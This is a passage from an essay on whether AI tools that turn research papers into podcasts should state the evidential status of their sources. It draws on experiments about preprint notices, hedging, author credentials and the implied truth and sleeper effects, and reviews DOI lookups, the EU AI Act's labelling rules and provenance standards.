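The vaccine study also tested hedges, which worked where the preprint notice hadn't. In some versions, the scientists qualified their claims with words such as "may" and "could" and admitted that they didn't know why people react differently to the vaccine. Readers of these versions thought the science was less certain, found the scientists and the reporting less credible, and were less willing to be vaccinated. In the booster experiment, "may" and "could" alone made the science seem less certain to the general public (3.70 out of 7, compared with 3.39), with no significant loss of trust.

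A podcast that drops the preprint notice may mislead listeners less than one that turns "may improve sleep" into "improves sleep," because most listeners probably would have understood the hedge but may not have understood the notice. Keeping a paper's hedges might therefore help the average listener more than adding the word "preprint," although the hosts' habit of saying "I think, you know" could make real hedges harder to notice.

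Hedges can also create doubt beyond the point they qualify. The uncertainty in the vaccine article was about side effects, and every version included a scientist's assurance that people without side effects need not worry about whether the vaccine worked. Readers of the hedged versions still became less favorable toward the vaccine. The effects were small and occurred mainly among people who prefer to hear only about settled science. Ratcliff and colleagues note that hedging has often had neutral or positive effects on other topics, so people may have been unusually sensitive because vaccines were just becoming widely available.

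A more direct signal is to state how good the evidence is. In 2021, Claudia Schneider and colleagues published two experiments in which 2,140 Americans saw an infographic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Some versions rated the quality of the evidence as high or low, and others gave no rating. People who saw "low" trusted the information less than people who saw no rating (d = 0.25), and thought eye protection was less effective. People who saw "high" responded about the same as those who saw no rating.

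People seem to have assumed that the evidence was good unless told otherwise. This is some of the best support for the fourth premise, because listeners would make the same assumption about a podcast that leaves out the weakness of its source. It also suggests that ratings can help people tell strong evidence from weak, since a "low" rating reduced trust and a "high" rating did not change it. But this was shown with a single printed graphic, and someone has to judge the evidence before it can be rated. Peer-review status is easier to look up, though it is a much rougher guide to quality.

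### An author's credentials

Podcasts could also tell listeners who wrote the source. *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility* (Ulsperger, Pfannenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which German participants read the same short text about protection against natural disasters after a description of its supposed author. In the first, with 203 people recruited through a university mailing list, the text scored 4.85 out of 7 for credibility when the author was described as an academic with long experience, and 4.47 when the author was described as an interested amateur whose hometown had flooded. The second, with 182 people from more varied backgrounds, found no significant difference.

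The researchers suspected that readers had also treated the amateur's experience of a flood as expertise. In a third experiment, with 206 people, they varied academic credentials and personal experience separately. A doctorate and an academic career raised the text's credibility by about half a point. Firsthand experience of a major flood and practical work on flood prevention made no significant difference.

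Credentials are reasonable evidence when a reader can't check the claims, but they describe the author, not the study. The text in these experiments was written by ChatGPT and made the very strong claim that nature-based measures alone were enough to prevent natural disasters. An academic title made it more believable without adding any support. A podcast that accurately introduced the magnesium preprint as the work of "Dr. So-and-so, a leading sleep researcher" could also make a weak study look stronger.

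If an amateur wrote the crank paper about gravity and magnetism, omitting this could also matter, because listeners would lose a reason to doubt the paper. Judging by the experiments, the effect would be modest, at around half a point or less. Participants had to read a written description of the author before the text, and the researchers excluded anyone who later couldn't remember the author's gender. A name that a synthetic host mentions once would probably have less influence.

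### When some podcasts carry a notice and others don't

A notice can also affect how people judge content that doesn't carry it. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may trust false articles without an AI label more, because they will assume a person wrote them. Their experiment couldn't test this, because each person saw only one article.

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found something similar with fact-checking labels in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In an experiment with 5,271 people, putting warnings on some false headlines made those headlines seem a little less accurate, but the false headlines without warnings seemed more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, which asked 1,568 people what they would consider sharing. The pattern disappeared when some true headlines carried a "verified" mark, because a missing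 warning no longer suggested that somebody had checked the headline and approved it.

The implied truth effect doesn't always appear. In a 2020 study by Katherine Clayton and colleagues, tagging some headlines as "Disputed" or "Rated false" didn't change how accurate people thought the untagged ones were. A general warning about misleading articles did lower belief in true headlines. These experiments all used news headlines, so it's uncertain how strong the effect would be for research podcasts.

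The logic behind it is still sound. Suppose a tool makes podcasts from 200 papers, half of them preprints, and calls a paper a preprint only if the text does. In 2020, Wingen and colleagues checked 200 preprints from two social science servers and found that only 27.5% stated that they were preprints. At that rate, the tool would put a notice on about 28 of the 100 podcasts about preprints. Of the 172 podcasts without a notice, about 72 (42%) would also be about preprints.

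Before the notices were added, half of the podcasts were about preprints. A podcast without a notice is now slightly more likely to be about a peer-reviewed paper, so it's reasonable to trust it slightly more. But a listener who took the missing notice as proof of peer review would be wrong 42% of the time. Labeling only some preprints could therefore make the 72 unmarked ones, including any weak ones, seem more credible without any new evidence. Stating the status of every paper, even if it is peer-reviewed or its status is unknown, should avoid most of this.

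### Remembering the claim but not the warning

Even a notice that works at first may wear off. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss reported an experiment in which students read articles credited to sources they trusted or distrusted. Some students were told that an article about atomic submarines was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first, articles credited to trusted sources changed more opinions. Four weeks later the difference had almost disappeared, partly because students had come to agree more with the articles credited to distrusted sources. Psychologists call this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect.

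The students may have remembered the source but stopped connecting it with the claim. In 1953 Herbert Kelman and Hovland played students a recorded talk on juvenile delinquency, which they attributed to a speaker who seemed either trustworthy or disreputable. Three weeks later they reminded some of the students who the speaker was, and among those students the trustworthy speaker was again more persuasive than the disreputable one. This is one of the few relevant experiments to use audio, although it used a single speech and the cue was about the speaker, not the evidence.

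The sleeper effect later proved hard to reproduce. In 1988 Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues published 17 experiments showing that it occurred reliably when people learned after the message, rather than before it, that they shouldn't trust it. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín also found a stronger effect when the warning came afterward. The effect was also stronger when both the message and the warning had made a strong impression at first, and when people were able and motivated to think about the message.

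This suggests that a podcast should state the source's status at the beginning. A notice in the closing seconds, or in a description that people read after listening, is more likely to lose its influence while people still remember the claim. The British experiment put its label at the end of the article, but it and the other experiments on AI labels and preprints measured reactions only immediately afterward, so they don't show how people would judge the same claims a month later.

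A reminder could help, and readers get one from the banner whenever they return to a preprint's web page. Someone who remembers the magnesium podcast in a pharmacy doesn't get one. But the sleeper effect can't add much if the notice had little effect when people heard it. If hearing that the paper hasn't been peer reviewed lowers its rating by 0.3 points, forgetting the notice should restore only about 0.3 points. For most listeners, the larger problem is probably that the notice never made them doubt the claim.

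## Should tools state the evidential status of their sources?

Telling people that a paper is a preprint usually changes their ratings by only a few tenths of a point, but it could still be worth doing if it costs almost nothing. The argument that the makers of AI conversion tools have a duty to do it has four premises:

1. Conversion removes information that the audience needs to judge the source.
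2. The tool can often recover that information cheaply.
3. The audience often can't.
4. If a company's product removes information that people need, and the company can restore it far more easily than they can, it should do so.

Premise 4 is the moral part of the argument, and it applies only when the tool's output leaves out signs of the source's evidential status. A photocopier copies weak papers as well as strong ones, but nobody thinks its maker should warn people about them, because the copy still has the preprint banner at the top. A podcast made from the same paper may not include any such notice. By this reasoning, the duty to warn is weaker for an AI summary shown beside a clear link to the paper, and stronger for an audio file that anyone can download and repost.

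Whoever uploads and shares the paper also has some responsibility, but may not have read it or may want to promote it. The tool's maker sets the default for all users, including careless and dishonest ones.

### Whether status is worth knowing

One objection to premise 1 is that evidential status is a poor guide to truth, as the success of paper mills shows. But even a poor guide can be useful. Suppose 60% of the findings in a field's journals hold up, compared with 40% of those in its preprints, and podcasts cover equal numbers of each. A listener who doesn't know whether a podcast is about a journal article or a preprint should give its finding a 50% chance of being right. Knowing the paper's status should move that estimate to 60% or 40%. The change is modest, but preprint notices also had modest effects in experiments, so there is little sign that people overreact to them.

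A tool can also give more direct information about the evidence, such as the number of participants, which it can usually find in the text. The main weakness of the magnesium preprint is that only 30 people took part, and a larger unreviewed trial could easily be better evidence than a tiny published one. The tool could say, "Outside experts haven't reviewed this study, and only 30 people took part." For the large trial, it could say that a journal published the study and that 3,000 people took part. Listeners would then have a reason to rate the two podcasts differently.

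### How a tool could look up a paper

Most journal articles have a DOI, and so do many preprints. Publishers usually register DOIs with Crossref, a nonprofit that keeps a free public record for each one. A conversion tool could use these records in four steps:

1. **Find the identifier.** The software looks for a DOI in the uploaded file. If there isn't one, it searches by title and author, and accepts only a close match.
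2. **Read the record.** Crossref lists preprints separately from journal articles, and its record for a preprint can link to the version a journal later published.
3. **Look for a retraction.** Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and made it free to use, so the tool can check thousands of retractions this way.
4. **Check again later.** If the podcast stays on the company's servers, the software can repeat the search and update the notice.

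The technology is not new. Zotero, a free program for organizing references, has warned users about retracted papers in their libraries since 2019.

However, the records have gaps. Preprint servers miss some links to published versions, so a tool might call a paper unreviewed after a journal has reviewed it. A journal article may also be an editorial or a letter that no outside expert examined. Nor is a DOI a sign of quality, because Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives DOIs to unreviewed documents. The crank paper about gravity and magnetism could have one.

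A notice should therefore state only what the software found, such as "We found no retraction notice", and not conclude that "this paper is reliable". The software should also read the paper itself. A search for the bixonimania papers would have shown only that they were preprints, but the authors admitted in the methods sections that they had made everything up.

### Who decides what is fringe

Many documents have no publication record. If someone uploads a theory of gravity, the tool could report that it found no journal article or preprint with that title. It could also ask the uploader what the document is and attribute the answer: "The person who made this podcast describes the source as a lecture handout." The uploader might lie, but listeners would at least know who provided the description.

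Calling the theory "fringe" would be more informative, but someone would have to decide which theories deserve the word. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* (Williams, 2026) makes a philosophical case against giving AI that job. The paper is about "knowledge intermediaries," the journalists, podcasters and others who carry information from researchers to the public. Williams thinks AI should be one more fallible intermediary that others can challenge, not an authority that decides what the rest may pass on.

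Part of the argument is that designers of an AI fact-checker face a circular problem. They can't know that the claims it flags are false without knowing that its method is reliable, and vice versa.

Williams doubts that expert consensus can do enough to solve the problem. Most of the facts on which experts have reached lasting agreement, such as that the Sun is a star, aren't disputed in politics. Dissenting experts also sometimes accept a joint position because a decision is urgent. General tests of research quality have problems too. A rule that favors studies others can easily replicate may undervalue good work suited to local conditions, or work by researchers who can't afford the latest equipment.

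The circle is less of a problem in simple cases. Anyone can check a journal issue and see that the Copenhagen exercise study isn't there, and Williams accepts that some misinformation is obvious. But a tool that labeled theories by expert opinion would have marked continental drift as fringe for decades.

A notice that only reports whether a journal has published or retracted a paper doesn't need that kind of judgment. Others can check this, and they can easily challenge a wrong notice. Williams mainly criticizes AI fact-checking, downranking and censorship, whereas a status notice leaves the podcast unchanged. It might even help the public debate that Williams favors, because a rival podcaster can criticize a weak source more effectively after learning what it is.

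Choosing which facts to report is still a judgment, and mentioning peer review favors people with access to journals. An independent researcher with good data and no publications would get the same "no record found" notice as a crank. This is a real drawback, but without notices, synthetic hosts make the two sound equally good, so listeners still can't tell whose work is better.

Tool makers can reduce the unfairness by also reporting facts that don't depend on an institution, such as the number of participants, whether there was a comparison group, and whether the data are public. They should probably leave out the author's title, which can add credibility without adding evidence.

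*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* also raises a "symmetry problem," in which bad intermediaries can copy whatever good ones do to win trust. Someone could easily have a synthetic host announce that a crank paper had passed peer review. A status notice should therefore link to the record, though only some listeners will follow the link.

### Private documents and tired listeners

Premise 3 is false for some users. A student who turns her own lecture notes into a podcast already knows that no journal has published them. For private listening, a tool could show a research paper's status on screen before it makes the podcast, and show nothing for other documents. This would still help someone who had saved a PDF from social media without realizing it was a preprint.

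Once the student downloads the podcast, the company can't know who will hear it. A sensible default would be to add a spoken notice to any exported file, perhaps with an option to remove it from obviously personal material.

Listeners may also tire of notices. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which cover AI labels, recommend keeping notices proportionate to avoid "banner blindness," in which people stop noticing them. Tools could show fewer notices by putting them only on weak sources, but people may then take a missing notice as a sign of quality, as they did in the experiments with fact-checking labels.

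It's hard to avoid both problems completely. The best compromise is probably for every podcast about research to include one short sentence on the evidential status of its source, with details that change from paper to paper. A six-second sentence would take 1% of a ten-minute podcast. Listeners might be less likely to ignore it than a warning that is always the same, because they couldn't predict the details, but an experiment would have to confirm this.

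### Six designs compared

| Design | Example for the magnesium preprint | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentence at the start | "Outside experts haven't reviewed this study, and only 30 people took part." | Listeners may skip it or forget it |
| Hedges kept in the script | "In this trial, people who took magnesium reported better sleep." | Doesn't reveal that the paper is a preprint |
| On-screen source card | The title, the date and "Preprint: not peer reviewed" | Doesn't work in audio |
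| Notice that travels with the file | A status and a link stored in the audio file's data | Apps may delete it or not show it |
| No two-host conversation | One voice reads a short, plain summary | Users may switch to a livelier tool |
| Expert check before release | A sleep researcher corrects the script | Takes time and money |

For podcasts, the best single choice is a spoken sentence stating the source's status before the claim. The sentence stays in the recording when someone downloads the episode, and a warning heard before a claim is less likely to lose its influence later. Keeping the source's hedges as well would help listeners who don't know what a preprint is.

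Neither can reflect a retraction that happens after the recording. A link stored in the file could lead to the paper's current record, but only if the podcast app displays the link. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidance on synthetic media, supports marks that stay attached to content, but warns that transparency is only as effective as "its implementation and interpretation" (Partnership on AI).

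A tool could remove some of the undeserved enthusiasm by refusing to use the two-host style for weak sources. The case for refusing is clearest when a paper has been retracted, because the tool can rely on the journal's decision instead of judging the science. Even then, a student might have a good reason to want a podcast about what went wrong, so a critique would be better than a complete refusal. Yale's ban on AI summaries of preprints is stricter, but Yale controls what it publishes. A general tool with a similar ban would lose users to competitors with looser rules.

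### PaperTok's credit screen

PaperTok's closing screen is an early version of a source card. It shows the paper's first page and its authors' names for two seconds. All 18 researchers who tried the system liked this screen. One said it showed viewers that "it's an actual paper, not just some random stuff on Twitter."

The screen was partly meant to limit misinformation. According to *PaperTok*, the picture of the first page indicates that the source is peer-reviewed, but it doesn't, because the tool takes the picture from whatever PDF the user uploads. A preprint can look much like a published article, and two seconds is hardly long enough to read a small banner. The screen might therefore make the magnesium preprint seem more credible than it should.

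It's unclear how much the screen affected viewers. At least four of the 100 members of the public in the study commented favorably on it. But PaperTok's videos didn't score significantly higher for believability, accuracy or trustworthiness than those of SciSpace, a plainer tool that mostly shows figures from the paper. The two tools' videos also differed in their scripts and pictures, so the comparison can't isolate the screen's effect. All the videos were based on published conference papers, so the study couldn't test the screen's effect in videos based on weak sources.

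Two of the researchers suggested that the screen also show where and when the paper appeared. Viewers could then see the paper's status, especially if the screen displayed "preprint" in large letters and stayed up longer.

The screen also names the person who made the video, on the theory that people check their work more carefully when their reputation is at stake. Some of the researchers were uncomfortable with this. One removed their name because the AI had done the work, and another felt "more like an approver" than a creator. Sixteen of the 18 used one of the AI's scripts unchanged. Accuracy was their most common reason for choosing a script, but half of the researchers thought the system had oversimplified their work. Most accepted this as a consequence of keeping the video short. Authors may therefore catch false statements but still approve videos that leave out limitations.

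### Podcasts that a tutor checked

In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied an experiment with a more demanding approach in a first-year economics course at a British university. For the macroeconomics half of the course, the lecturer used NotebookLM to make podcasts, lists of questions and study guides. A graduate teaching assistant checked everything against the course materials and revised or regenerated anything vague or wrong. Students then received the checked versions under the label "AI-generated and academically verified." The microeconomics half had no such materials, and neither half had any the year before.

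Each year's class had 85 students, who took one exam covering both halves. Macroeconomics marks were 2.34 points out of 50 higher than the microeconomics marks would have predicted. The benefit was concentrated among the weakest students.

| Marks below 30 out of 50 | Year before | Year with materials |
|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics, with AI materials in the second year | 20 | 9 |
| Microeconomics, never with AI materials | 6 | 16 |

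The study reports a fall of 24.7 percentage points in the share of marks below 30, an important boundary for British degrees. That is equivalent to 21 students, but only 11 come from the improvement in macroeconomics, and the other ten come from the decline in microeconomics. Students may have spent more revision time on macroeconomics, which had the new materials, and neglected microeconomics. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

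The study also can't show that the checking helped, because no group received the same materials unchecked. Extra podcasts and practice questions might have helped weak students anyway.

The interviews are more informative about the label. One student distrusted AI but trusted the teaching assistant, and another took the materials seriously after seeing a name they knew from tutorials. Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label encouraged students to use the materials but did not end their scrutiny. One student did become more critical, by their own account, but another had been waiting for a mistake and then "relaxed," and a third was glad to concentrate on understanding instead of checking facts. The label apparently did reduce scrutiny for some students, which was reasonable as long as the teaching assistant had checked the materials.

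The assistant checked that the podcasts matched the lecturer's slides and readings, and nobody needed to ask whether standard economics was well supported. If someone checked the magnesium podcast in the same way, "academically verified" would mean only that it matched the preprint, but many listeners would think an expert had confirmed that magnesium improves sleep. A safer label would be "A sleep researcher has checked that this podcast matches the paper. Outside experts haven't reviewed the paper itself."

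The assistant estimated that making and checking a week's materials took about 30 minutes, which is manageable for a course. At 30 minutes per episode, Inception Point AI, which claimed 3,000 new episodes a week, would need 1,500 hours of work a week, or about 40 full-time employees. Dang and Nguyen warn that a label may stay in use after the checking behind it has become careless, and they recommend recording who checked what and when.

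### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which contains Europe's main rules on AI labels, took effect on August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems, but Fadilpašić (2026) points out in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that the delay doesn't apply to Article 50. The one exception is that makers of generative systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

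Article 50 has four main requirements:

- Companies must design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one.
- Companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can identify it as artificial.
- Organizations must inform people when they use AI to recognize emotions or sort people by physical characteristics.
- Organizations must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

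None of these covers the quality of the source. The European Commission says the purpose is to help people recognize AI-generated content and interactions, to reduce deception and misinformation. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that Article 50 also does not restrict what people use AI for. A company can therefore comply fully with Article 50 while publishing a podcast about a crank theory.

Some podcasts may not need a visible or spoken AI label. The fourth requirement covers text on scientific subjects of public interest, but it covers audio only if the audio counts as a deepfake. The Commission's guidance gives AI audio that clones a podcast's regular presenters as an example of a deepfake, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). Academia.edu's synthetic version of its chief executive might also qualify if it sounds like him. It is less clear whether NotebookLM's anonymous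 hosts would. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the legal definition is broad and doesn't require an intention to deceive, but the content must resemble a real person, place, thing or event. A company might therefore have to label a written summary of the magnesium preprint but not a podcast with the same words.

The law comes closest to addressing quality in an exemption for text. An organization can omit the AI label if a person with relevant expertise has reviewed the content and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to PPC Land, the review must include fact-checking, not just a spelling check. This gives publishers a reason to check AI summaries. But publishers that do so can then omit the label, so readers learn neither that an AI wrote the summary nor that the source was a preprint.

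The law also doesn't require people to label what they make with AI for purely personal, nonprofessional purposes. Platforms that only host other people's content have no duty to label it either, though the European Commission encourages them to preserve existing marks.

Independent experts wrote the voluntary code that accompanies the law, and the Commission published it on June 10, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* reports that the code calls for a spoken disclaimer in plain language for audio that needs a label, with reminders in longer recordings. Companies that follow the code could add the source's status to this disclaimer in about three extra seconds, for example by saying, "AI made this podcast from a study that outside experts haven't reviewed."

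### Technical standards and platform rules

The other main standards and policies also concern AI use, accuracy or the identity of the publisher.

| Standard or policy | What it covers | Closest it comes to the quality of the source |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA Content Credentials, a technical standard for recording a file's history | Who or what made a file, and how it has changed | Can list the files that went into it |
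| YouTube's disclosure rule, introduced in 2024 | Realistic content that someone has made or altered with AI | None, but separate panels identify some accredited health organizations and licensed professionals |
| Spotify's AI credits, announced in 2025 | How musicians used AI in a song | None |
| Google's launch notice for Audio Overviews | Warns that the discussions aren't comprehensive or objective | Concerns how the podcast treats a topic, not whether the source is sound |

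YouTube's health panels give information about who runs a channel, not about the studies it discusses. A hospital could upload an AI podcast about a paper that a journal later retracts, and the panel would still correctly identify the hospital but not mention the retraction. The panels would be more useful against the synthetic doctors, because they have no license.

Content Credentials could do more without a major change. Software can check that nobody has tampered with the record, but the standard provides no check on whether the content is true. A tool can list the magnesium preprint as an "ingredient" of the podcast, and developers can add entries of their own, such as a DOI. A podcast app could then look up the paper each time someone pressed play and show a retraction notice, even if the journal issued it long after the recording. This would require the conversion tool to store the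 DOI, hosting services to keep it in the file, and the app to display the result.
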